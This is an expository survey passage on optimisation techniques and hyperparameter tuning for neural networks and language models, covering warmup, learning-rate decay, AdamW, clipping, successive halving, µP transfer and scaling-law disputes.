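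Topollai and Choromanska explain the late benefit with a quadratic that has a steep and a flat direction. With the earlier curvatures of 20 and 0.1, a peak rate of 0.0999 is just below the limit. Twenty steps at that rate leave 96% of the error in the steep direction and 82% in the flat one. The steep error shrinks slowly because each step overshoots almost as far as it corrects. A twenty-step warmup passes through rates near 0.05, which remove nearly all of the steep error. It leaves less than a billionth of that error and 90% of the flat one. Warmup therefore makes less progress in flat directions but removes errors that would persist at the peak rate. In this model, the best warmup for a very long run is zero if the peak rate is below 2/(20 + 0.1), or about 0.0995. Above that, the best warmup is a share of the whole run that grows with the peak rate.

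### Training at the edge of stability

In a real network, the limit changes during training. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained networks by gradient descent on the full training set, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. On a quadratic, training would stall or diverge at this point, but the networks' loss kept falling over longer stretches, even though it didn't fall at every step. They called this regime the edge of stability.

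Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability in language models of up to 787 million weights. At each of more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, they replaced the loss with a local quadratic, cancelled out its negative curvature, and simulated training on it at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed bounded at the rate in use but diverged at a slightly higher one, a sign that training was at the edge. The edge disappeared after a large enough drop in the learning rate, and when batches were small.

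Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They varied both the batch size and the learning rate, and found a model of 150 million weights near an edge at every batch size they tried. Noise between batches sets the limit when batches are small or medium, and curvature sets it when they are large. They argue that Cai and colleagues could not separate the two causes by changing the learning rate alone. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) also treats noise as essential. It credits Andreyev and Beneventano with finding that, with small batches, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient settles at 2/η, while the curvature of the full loss stays lower.

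The constant in the rule is less reliable than the pattern. *The Road Taken* (2026) compares many optimisers using a ratio that should equal 1 at the edge, and reports values from 0.79 to 21.07.

The guarantee that SGD finds nearly stationary points requires a learning rate η of at most 1/M, where M is an upper limit on the curvature. If the curvature reaches 2/η, M must be at least that large, so η is at least twice what the theorem allows. Many successful runs therefore violate the learning-rate condition of the best-known proof about them. Quadratic models still approximate the loss fairly well over short stretches, especially late in training. Meterez and colleagues found that near the end of training, a local quadratic model could predict the fall in loss to within 10% over as much as a tenth of the run, but near the beginning it failed almost at once.

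### Decay

Lowering the learning rate during training is an older idea, which goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's work on noisy equations in 1951. It deals with the noise in batch gradients. If each gradient in the one-weight example has an added error with variance s², the weight never settles at the minimum, and the loss levels off at an average of

ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

With s² = 1 and h = 20, this is 0.025 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.0013 at 0.005. The higher rate makes faster progress in flat directions, but the lower one ends closer to the minimum, so it makes sense to start with a high rate and reduce it during training.

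There are many ways to decay the learning rate. The cosine schedule, which Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter published in 2016, follows half a cosine wave. Linear decay over T steps sets the learning rate at step t to η_t = η(1 − t/T), where η is the initial rate. A proof shows that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, no schedule gives the final weights a better worst-case rate of convergence than linear decay. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) cites these results and notes that training a language model is not a convex problem, though it often behaves like one.

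That resemblance has proved useful. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) calculates the convex bound for schedules that hold the rate constant and then lower it to zero. When the peak rate is tuned for each schedule, decaying over the whole run gives the best bound. When the peak rate is fixed at a suboptimal value, a shorter decay can be better. Experiments on real models show the same pattern. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) compared linear and cosine decay on language models, tuning the learning rate for each. Linear decay did as well or better, and stopping the cosine at a tenth of the peak rate, once a common practice, made performance somewhat worse. Defazio adds that cosine schedules work well in long runs of some image networks, so the result doesn't hold everywhere.

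### Momentum and AdamW

Momentum, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1964, replaces the gradient with a running sum of recent gradients:

u ← βu + g

w ← w − ηu

In a steep direction the gradient changes sign from step to step, so the past gradients that momentum sums partly cancel. In a flat direction they add up, and with β = 0.9 the steps become ten times as long. On a convex quadratic, momentum provably cuts the number of steps from about the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature to about the square root of that ratio, if one knows both curvatures and sets η and β accordingly. It also raises the stability limit on η from 2/h to 2(1 + β)/h, or from 0.1 to 0.19 in the example with h = 20.

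Momentum still uses one learning rate for all weights, although gradients in different parts of a large network can differ greatly in size. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba's Adam, from 2014, scales the step for each weight separately. Loshchilov and Hutter's AdamW of 2017 changed how it handles weight decay, and according to Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, it remains the standard choice for large language models. At step t it computes, for every weight,

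m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

w ← (1 − ηδ)w − ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε)

m is a running average of the gradient, and v is a running average of its square. Both start at 0, and the divisions in the third line correct for that. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If one weight always has a gradient of 10 and another always has a gradient of 0.001, both move by about η per step. The original Adam added a penalty on large weights to g, which meant the penalty was also divided by √v̂, so weights with large gradients hardly decayed. AdamW applies the decay δ directly to the weights, without that division.

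The convergence results for Adam depend on whether the problem or the settings are chosen first. In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed that for any β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam diverges. The usual values, such as 0.9 and 0.999, fall in this range. But people who train networks start with a problem and choose the settings to suit it. For this case, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge to infinity.

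The threshold rises as batches get smaller, so anyone who reduces the batch size may have to increase β₂. Nobody calculates the threshold for a real network. People try a value and raise it if training goes badly. In general, the theorem guarantees only that training gets near stationary points, with a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t.

### Gradient clipping

Some batches produce a gradient many times longer than usual, and one such step can undo a great deal of training. In 2013 Razvan Pascanu, Tomas Mikolov and Yoshua Bengio proposed shortening these gradients for recurrent networks, which process sequences one item at a time:

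g ← g · min(1, τ/‖g‖)

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ to length τ and keeps its direction. *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise and (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2025) gives two reasons why this helps. The noise in the gradients can be heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. Curvature can also grow with the length of the gradient, so long gradients appear where only short steps are safe. The paper seeks guarantees for convex losses.

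Clipping can also bias the average gradient. Suppose that at the minimum, nine batches out of ten have a gradient of 1 and the tenth has −9, so the average is 0. Clipping with τ = 1 changes the −9 to −1, which raises the average to 0.8 and moves training away from the minimum. Standard analyses therefore predict that clipped SGD stalls at some distance from the optimum. *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves that this bias disappears if the batches are large enough and the noise vanishes along with the full gradient, as it can in a network large enough to fit every example. *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) proves that a method without clipping also converges to stationary points under heavy-tailed noise. The method keeps a running average of the gradients (a form of momentum) and divides it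 by its length.

In a well-tuned run, gradient clipping may be only a safeguard that never activates. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), about a language model from Alibaba, reports that at the chosen learning rate and batch size, the largest gradient norm reached only 28% of the clipping threshold. It had reached 51% under the previous recipe, which used smaller batches.

### Normalisation layers

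Good starting weights keep signals at a steady size only until training changes them. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy's batch normalisation, from 2015, restores the size at every step. For each unit it subtracts the mean over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation,

x̂ = (x − mean)/√(variance + ε)

and then applies a scale and a shift that training learns. Layer normalisation, which is usual in language models, takes the mean and variance over the units of a layer instead. Ioffe and Szegedy thought that their method worked by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues disputed this in 2018, with experiments in which batch normalisation helped even when they made those distributions unstable on purpose. They suggested that it makes the loss smoother.

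If the weights before a normalisation layer all double, the layer's input x and its standard deviation double too, so the output stays the same (ignoring ε). The loss therefore depends only on the direction of these weights. Doubling them also halves the gradient, and a given change alters the direction of a vector twice as long about half as much. Under plain SGD, the effective learning rate is therefore proportional to η/‖w‖², a point that Twan van Laarhoven made in 2017 and Defazio recounts.

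Weight decay then has a different job from the one it has in a linear classifier. Each gradient step makes the weights slightly longer and adds about η²‖g‖² to their squared length. Decay removes about 2ηδ‖w‖². Once the two balance,

η‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2ηδ)

The left side is the length of a step relative to the weights. Configuration C of the photograph example has a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, which gives a relative step length of 1%. A learning rate of 0.05 with a weight decay of 0.001 gives the same 1%. In layers like these, the two hyperparameters act largely through their product, so it makes little sense to look for the best value of either one alone.

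### Early stopping

As training goes on, a network can begin to memorise its examples, so the validation error rises while the training loss still falls. Early stopping measures the validation error at intervals, ends the run after a set number of checks (the patience) without improvement, and keeps the weights that scored best. Lutz Prechelt compared several early-stopping rules in 1998.

For a linear model with a squared loss and weights that start at zero, stopping early has an effect similar to a penalty on large weights of strength about 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. In a direction of curvature h, gradient descent covers a share 1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ of the distance to the best fit, and a penalty of strength c gives a share of h/(h + c). With η = 0.01, t = 100 and c = 1/(ηt) = 1, the shares are 9.5% and 9.1% for h = 0.1, and 99% and 83% for h = 5, so the match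 is closest in flat directions. For deep networks this is only an analogy. Early stopping can also conflict with a decay schedule, because the validation error often levels off while the learning rate is high and drops once the rate is lowered. A stopping rule with a short patience setting ends the run before that drop.

### More heuristics, more hyperparameters

Each of these techniques improves training in many cases, and each gives the outer loop more to decide.

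| Heuristic | Settings it adds | Settings whose good values it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Scale of the starting weights | Learning rate, warmup length |
| Warmup | Length, starting rate | Peak learning rate |
| Decay | Shape, length, final rate | Peak learning rate, number of steps |
| Momentum and AdamW | β₁, β₂, ε | Learning rate, batch size, weight decay |
| Clipping | Threshold τ | Learning rate, batch size |
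| Normalisation | Type and position of the layers | Learning rate, weight decay |
| Early stopping | Patience, interval between checks | Weight decay, decay schedule |

Adding just one setting from each row, with five values per setting, would expand the earlier grid from 25 combinations of learning rate and weight decay to almost two million combinations.

Training settings interact, so tuning them one at a time can miss the best combination. Topollai and Choromanska tuned the peak learning rate twice, once with warmup of any length and once with warmup capped at 1,000 steps. The cap could change which rate performed best, and it made some of the highest rates unusable. Someone who fixes a short warmup before tuning the learning rate will find the best rate for that warmup, but may wrongly conclude that higher rates are bad for the model.

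However, a heuristic can make training less sensitive to the exact settings. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that warmup widens the range of learning rates that work well, which may explain its popularity. The Qwen team found that raising or lowering the learning rate by a factor of √2 barely changed the loss. So a larger search space makes it much harder to prove that a configuration is the best, but not necessarily harder to find a good one.

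### Removing settings again

Another line of research tries to take hyperparameters out. For convex losses with gradients no longer than G, the best constant learning rate for K steps is

η = D/(G√K)

where D is the distance from the starting weights to a minimum. Nobody knows D in advance. Methods such as Prodigy estimate it during the run and adjust the learning rate to match.

In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods on the eight tasks of AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how fast a training algorithm reaches a target score. Each method had to use the same settings for every task. With their published defaults, only one method reached any target, and only on one task. Kasimbeg and colleagues then searched for better values of the remaining settings, such as weight decay, β₁ and β₂, trying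 200 configurations for each schedule length. After this search, the two best methods, Prodigy and Mechanic, reached four or five targets. Their benchmark scores were 0.477 and 0.469, compared with 0.498 for AdamW after an equally large search that included the learning rate.

Removing the learning rate therefore saved no tuning effort. All the best methods in that search still needed a schedule, which meant deciding how long to train. Schedule-Free Adam, which removes the decay schedule, did better. A version from an earlier competition reached seven of the eight targets.

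Defazio and colleagues introduced schedule-free training in 2024. It replaces decay with averaging and keeps two sets of weights, z and x:

y = (1 − β)z + βx

z ← z − γG(y)

x ← average of all z so far

Here G is the step that an ordinary optimiser such as AdamW would take, γ is its learning rate, and x is the finished model. Because the average smooths out the noise, γ doesn't have to shrink, and training can stop at any time. But *Through the River* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original method was sensitive to β and did poorly with large batches, and the improved version it proposes adds another constant. *Straight to Zero* (2025) raises a related objection to training at a constant rate, which is that the best rate depends on the length of the run.

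Defazio's ScheduleFree+ also sets the learning rate automatically. It builds on Polyak's rule, γ = (F − F*)/‖∇F‖², where F* is the lowest loss. For the quadratic, the rule gives 1/(2h) without using h. This is a quarter of the stability limit, and each step halves the error. For a language model, F* is unknown, and the published algorithm uses 0 instead.

ScheduleFree+ gives good results, especially in long runs. With 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per weight, it trained a model of 120 million weights to the same loss as a tuned linear schedule in 31% less training time. With 20 tokens per weight, the larger models did slightly worse with it than with linear decay. ScheduleFree+ still needs a warmup length, a weight decay, β₁, β₂, a clipping threshold and two settings for the averaging. In Defazio's experiments, the averaging settings that helped long runs either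 didn't help short ones or made them slightly worse. Getting the best result therefore still requires knowing roughly how long the run will be.

### What wide use is evidence of

Zhang and colleagues list the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek language models among those trained with Adam. Training such models is expensive and developers watch it closely, so they would have dropped a method that often failed. This record was a better guide to whether Adam works on such models than the 2018 proof that it can diverge. But the evidence covers only the kinds of network, data and batch size that people have tried, at settings they had tuned, and they seldom publish failed runs.

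Wide use of a heuristic is poor evidence that nothing else would work better. A new method is usually tested at settings that suit the old one, and because the settings interact, it can lose for that reason alone. The opposite bias also occurs, and poorly tuned baselines have produced speedups that later disappeared. Habits can also persist because nobody has checked them. Warmups of a fixed number of steps or a fixed share of the run are both standard. Topollai and Choromanska compared them with the best warmup they had tried at each peak learning rate. After 128,000 steps, the loss was higher than with the best warmup by an average of 0.0136 for a target of 1,000 steps, 0.0117 for a target of 10% of the run, and 0.0026 for lengths they had predicted from shorter runs.

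A direct comparison can show that one choice beats another. The Qwen team tested a gradual increase in batch size at the start of training, saw a brief advantage that vanished by the end, and dropped the idea. But such a test covers only the alternatives it includes. Even Topollai and Choromanska's best warmups are only the best among the lengths on a grid. Similarly, all the runs ever done with AdamW are a finite set of trials, so their scores cannot rule out a better optimiser that nobody has tried.

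## Judging a configuration from shorter or smaller runs

Full trials require a lot of computing, and a single one can take weeks for a large language model. People therefore test most configurations in short runs or on a smaller model, and use full-length runs for the ones that look promising. This can save a great deal of computing, but the best configuration after 10 epochs may not be the best after 100.

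### Successive halving

Successive halving starts many configurations and repeatedly stops the worse half. Zohar Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013 for choosing among options with random payoffs. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied it to hyperparameters. The user chooses the number of configurations, n, and a total budget, B. The method splits B equally among log₂ n rounds (rounded up). Each round has three steps.

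1. Split the round's budget equally among the remaining configurations, and continue training each from where it stopped.
2. Measure the validation loss of each.
3. Drop the half with the highest losses.

Suppose the owner draws 16 configurations at random and allows 640 epochs in total, which gives four rounds of 160 epochs.

| Round | Configurations | Extra epochs for each | Total epochs for each so far |
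|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 2 | 80 | 150 |

The search returns the better of the last two configurations. Training all 16 for 150 epochs would take 2,400 epochs, and splitting the 640 epochs equally would give each configuration only 40. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's experiments, successive halving tuned a support vector machine, choosing among 100 configurations, in less than a tenth of the time an equal split needed. On a model that predicts film ratings, the equal split took two to eight times as long as successive halving.

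The method can fail, as it might with configurations C and D in the photograph example. After 10 epochs, D has an error of 10.8% and C has 12.3%. If eight of the 16 configurations have a lower error than C at that point, the search drops C in the first round, even though C has the lowest error after 100 epochs. A longer first round makes this less likely, but the same budget then covers fewer configurations.

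Hyperband, which Lisha Li, Jamieson and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs several versions of successive halving with about the same budget each, so nobody has to choose a single length for the first round. One version starts many configurations on very short runs, others start fewer on longer runs, and the last trains a handful in full without dropping any. With five versions, Hyperband uses about five times as much compute as the best version alone, which is reasonable if nobody knows which version that is. The versions with short first rounds can still drop the best configuration, and the version with full runs is just a small random search.

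### Why a partial run cannot settle the order

Let ℓᵢ(t) be the validation loss of configuration i after t steps, and suppose that it would approach a final value νᵢ if training continued forever. Then there is some function γᵢ(t) that shrinks to zero and satisfies

|ℓᵢ(t) − νᵢ| ≤ γᵢ(t)

γᵢ can shrink arbitrarily slowly even when the loss has a final value. Jamieson and Talwalkar therefore conclude that a search can never rule out a configuration, because a run with a poor loss so far could still end below all the others. They also conclude that a search can't verify that a configuration is the best, or even within a given ε of the best.

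The argument about hidden dips applies to training time as well as to the search space, and the only way around it is to assume something about the rate of convergence. Apart from noise, someone who plans to stop at 100 epochs can compare 16 configurations by training each for 100 epochs, but this saves no computation. With shorter runs, the argument applies to the loss at epoch 100 just as it does to the loss at convergence.

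Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove when successive halving does succeed. Number the configurations from best to worst, so that ν₁ < ν₂ ≤ … ≤ νₙ, and let γ̄(t) be the largest of the γᵢ(t). Let γ̄⁻¹(a) be the first step at which γ̄ is at most a. Once γ̄ is less than half the gap between νᵢ and ν₁, configuration i can no longer appear better than configuration 1. The search returns the best configuration if its budget B is larger than

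z = 2⌈log₂ n⌉ · max i (1 + γ̄⁻¹((νᵢ − ν₁)/2))

where the maximum runs over i = 2, …, n and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The condition is milder than it would be if every configuration had to be separated from the best in the first round. With 16 configurations left, the search drops the best one only if eight others look better, and at least one of those eight must be well down the final ranking.

Suppose that after t epochs every run is within 100/t percentage points of its final error, and that the final errors are half a point apart. The best two configurations must then each train for 400 epochs to be separated. For 16 configurations, z is 6,416 epochs, ten times the budget in the table, while an equal split needs about 6,400. The guarantee favours successive halving only with more configurations. For n configurations with evenly spaced final losses, Jamieson and Talwalkar find that the required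 budget grows roughly like 4n log₂ n for successive halving and n² for an equal split. These are equal for 16 configurations, but with 256 configurations successive halving needs an eighth as much.

In practice the owner can't check whether B is larger than z, because this requires knowing both γ̄ and the gaps between final losses. The theorem also doesn't apply if two configurations tie for best. For smaller budgets there is a fallback guarantee that the regret is at most

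2⌈log₂ n⌉ · γ̄(B / (n⌈log₂ n⌉))

with the number in the last brackets rounded down. For 640 epochs this gives 80 percentage points, compared with 5 for an equal split. The case for successive halving therefore rests on experiments more than on these bounds. One advantage is that the algorithm doesn't use γ̄, so it needs no adjustment to benefit when losses converge quickly.

Other methods do make an assumption about loss curves. Freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation, which Kevin Swersky and colleagues proposed in 2014, pauses runs, predicts how each would continue, and resumes the most promising. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes these predictions with a neural network trained on learning curves from earlier tasks. At each step, the search trains the run with the highest expected gain in utility for one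 epoch. Utility could be the best accuracy so far minus a penalty for the epochs used. The search stops when utility has fallen too far below its peak, but it tolerates a larger fall if the predicted chance of improvement is high. Curves from similar tasks are sensible evidence, but they do not bound how slowly a new run might converge, so the stopping rule is a heuristic.

### How learning-rate decay changes the order

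A run with a high learning rate can have a higher loss than other runs for most of training and still end with the lowest, because gradient noise hides its progress in flat directions until the learning rate decays. This example adds a noiseless flat direction with a curvature of 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.02 to the earlier quadratic loss, which has a curvature of 20 and a noise variance of 1. The table shows two runs after 200 steps at a constant learning rate.

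| Learning rate | Loss from noise | Loss left in the flat direction | Total | Total after decay to zero, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.016 |

A search that compares the runs before decay picks 0.005, and one that compares them afterwards picks 0.05.

*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in language models with 47 million to 1.7 billion weights, trained on up to 300 billion tokens. The schedule held the learning rate constant, then lowered it over the last 20% of the tokens. The learning rate that gave the best results after decay was up to four times the one that gave the best results before it. The true ratio may be larger, because the best rate before decay was always the lowest one tested. Decay helped more with high learning rates, small batches,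 long runs and large models. This contradicts earlier work by Dimitri von Rütte and colleagues, who argued that decay lowers the loss by a constant amount and leaves the best settings largely unchanged. If that were true, researchers could save a lot of compute by tuning without decay, since the decay phases took about 79% of the compute in Ajroldi and colleagues' study.

A cosine schedule makes partial runs even harder to interpret because the learning rate at every step depends on the planned length. At epoch 50, a run planned for 100 epochs still has about half its peak learning rate, while a run planned for 50 has finished decaying and will usually have a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the final loss was clearly worse if the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. Comparing several training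 lengths properly therefore takes a separate run for each. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) aims to avoid this extra computation with schedules that hold the rate constant before decaying it.

Even if every run completes its schedule, the best peak learning rate depends on the length of the run. According to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), it is often proportional to T^(−α), where T is the number of training steps. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives α = 1/2 for a fixed batch size, while *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses α = 1/3 for language models that activate only some of their weights for each token. For a run ten times as long, these rules multiply the learning rate by 0.32 and 0.46, respectively. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the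 best rate fell with more data at a fixed batch size, but rose slightly when they also chose the best batch size.

### From narrow models to wide ones

Tuning a small model and using its settings on a large one works only if the best settings stay the same or change predictably as the model grows. Greg Yang and Edward Hu's maximal update parametrisation (µP), from 2021, rescales the starting weights and learning rates so that the best base learning rate should be about the same at every width.

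The scaling rules follow from how a unit adds up its inputs. In a hidden layer of width n, random starting weights with a variance proportional to 1/n keep the sum about the same size at every width, as in the earlier rule for ReLUs. The random terms partly cancel, but training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. If Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate η, the sum can change by about nη, so η must shrink like 1/n to keep that change the same at every width. An embedding layer looks up a stored list of numbers for each token instead of adding up n terms, so its learning rate can stay the same.

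*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) compares these rules with a standard parametrisation for AdamW. The table shows how each quantity scales with n.

| Part of the network | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, µP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 1 | 1/n | 1 |
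| Hidden layers | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |
| Last layer | 1/n | 1/n² | 1/n | 1/n |
| Layer normalisation | – | – | 1/n | 1 |

µP also divides attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the dimension of an attention head. Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.008 for every layer. At width 2,048, µP prescribes 0.001 for the hidden layers and still 0.008 for the embedding.

### What the infinite-width theory proves

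The theory behind µP shows that activations and their updates keep a steady size as width goes to infinity, assuming a fixed number of training steps, a fixed data set, and weight changes that align fully with the inputs. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the best learning rate also approaches a fixed value as width grows.

Soufiane Hayou gives such a proof for a simpler case in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025). It covers deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, trained by gradient descent on the full data set. In these networks, the best learning rate converges as the width grows. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) points out that convergence may be too slow to make transfer effective at the widths people use.

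Kalra and Barkeshli make this condition precise. Suppose that the best achievable loss approaches its limit like n^(−α), the logarithm of the best learning rate approaches its limit like n^(−β), and the curvature of the loss around the best rate grows like n^γ. The penalty for using the limiting rate at width n, relative to the loss that further widening could remove, is then proportional to n^κ with

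κ = α − 2β + γ

If κ is negative, errors in the learning rate matter less as models get wider. Kalra and Barkeshli measured κ = −2.64 for µP in runs of 10,000 steps at widths from 128 to 2,048.

That result comes from fitting curves to experiments, so applying it to larger models is extrapolation. Real training also breaks the theory's assumptions. The number of training steps far exceeds the network's width, weight changes line up only partly with the inputs, and developers use more data for larger models. Yet transfer often works, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested why by trying all 16 combinations of the four differences between µP and the standard rules. Nearly all of the benefit came from the higher learning rate for the embedding, and with that change alone, the standard rules transferred about as well as µP. Their models had up to about a billion weights, and they ran each configuration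 with only one seed.

### Where transfer fails

Weight decay is the least settled case. Atli Kosson and colleagues, in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), trained models of up to a billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The best learning rate transferred well only when they kept the product of learning rate and weight decay the same at every width. They argue that weight decay, rather than µP, keeps the relative size of the updates steady for most of training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports research in which µP helped mainly early in training.

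Keeping that product constant is a doubtful rule when larger models also train for longer, because the weights then decay over more steps. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) describes this conflict, but its 2,000-step runs were too short to show a significant benefit from any weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli found the same weakness when they trained every model on 20 tokens per weight. As they increased weight decay, κ rose to about zero for most of the parametrisations they tested, so widening the model no longer reduced the effect of errors in the learning rate.

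µP's original rules cover width but not depth. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), a learning rate tuned on a 12-layer image model of width 128 transferred well to wider models, but was apparently too large for a substantially deeper one. Researchers have proposed extensions for depth, but according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) they disagree about when these work. One proposal, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, scales the learning rate with depth to the power −3/2, so that doubling the depth divides the rate by 2.8. Their experiments on several architectures support the rule. The derivation, though, concerns the size of a single update at the start of training. A new data set can also change the best settings, a limitation that Yang and colleagues had noted themselves.

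### Fitting the trend instead

Another approach is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a formula to them. For N weights and D training tokens, Ajroldi and colleagues obtained

η = 0.371 · N^(−0.417) · D^(0.086)

b = 0.000099 · N^(0.145) · D^(0.460)

where η is the best learning rate and b the best batch size. They fitted these formulas to models of up to 983 million weights and tested them on one of 1.7 billion. Compared with the best settings on their grid, the predictions were off by an average of 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. Compared with the minimum of a smooth curve fitted to the same results, they were off by 28% and 10%.

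These errors are probably acceptable, because 37% is about a factor of √2, and a change of that size barely affected the loss in the Qwen team's test. But the test model was less than twice the size of the largest model used for fitting, and Ajroldi and colleagues say it is unclear whether such formulas hold at much larger scales.

Formulas from different studies also disagree. Ajroldi and colleagues compare their formulas with those from Houyi Li and colleagues (2025) and from *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024). The last two columns show what each formula gives for a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and for a model ten times as large trained on the same data.

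| Source | Formula for the best learning rate | 1.7 billion weights | 17 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 0.371 · N^(−0.417) · D^(0.086) | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.79 · N^(−0.713) · D^(0.307) | 0.0011 | 0.0002 |
| Porian and colleagues | 3.7 · N^(−0.36) | 0.0018 | 0.0008 |

The predictions differ by a factor of almost four, far more than the error on the held-out model. Each study used its own data, architecture and training settings, so a formula that works well in one laboratory may predict poorly in another. Estimates of how the best batch size grows with the number of tokens also vary widely, and *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* lists exponents from 0.33 to 0.82. With 100 times as many tokens, the lowest exponent would multiply the best batch size by about 4.5 and the highest by 44.

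### The disagreement over model size

The best-known dispute about extrapolating from small runs concerned model size. Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights and concluded that the best model size grows like C^0.73 and the best amount of data like C^0.27. By this rule, the best model for ten times the compute is more than five times as large and trains on less than twice as much data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

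Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer in 2022. From more than 400 models with up to 16 billion weights, they estimated that model size and training data should both grow like C^0.5, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and had used about the same compute on 300 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, applied to Chinchilla's compute, gives a model of roughly 800 billion weights, about 11 times Chinchilla's size.

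Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule was the cause. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all their runs, so the loss partway through a run was higher than it would have been if the learning rate had been properly decayed by that point. This makes training on less data look worse than it is. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and others in more than 900 runs, starting from Kaplan and colleagues' method and changing one thing at a time. The table shows the exponent for model size after each change. Each row keeps the previous row's settings, except that the last row returns to a constant learning rate after warmup.

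| Change | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.835 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten warmup for small models | 0.602 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tune learning rate, batch size and β₂ for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

Matching the decay to the run made only a small difference, and Porian and colleagues reached Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent without any decay. Mismatched decay does raise the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, but it was not the main cause of the different exponents. The exponent in the first line is higher than the 0.73 Kaplan and colleagues published because their figure included a correction for batch size. When Porian and colleagues used tuned settings to imitate that correction, they got 0.717.

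The long warmup had a larger effect. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 warmup steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. With little compute, only a small model could train on enough tokens to get past warmup, so the best size at small budgets came out too low. The constraint disappeared at larger budgets, which made the best size seem to grow faster than it does. Warmup and optimiser settings accounted for about three-fifths of the drop from 0.835 to 0.497, though making the changes in another order could give different shares.

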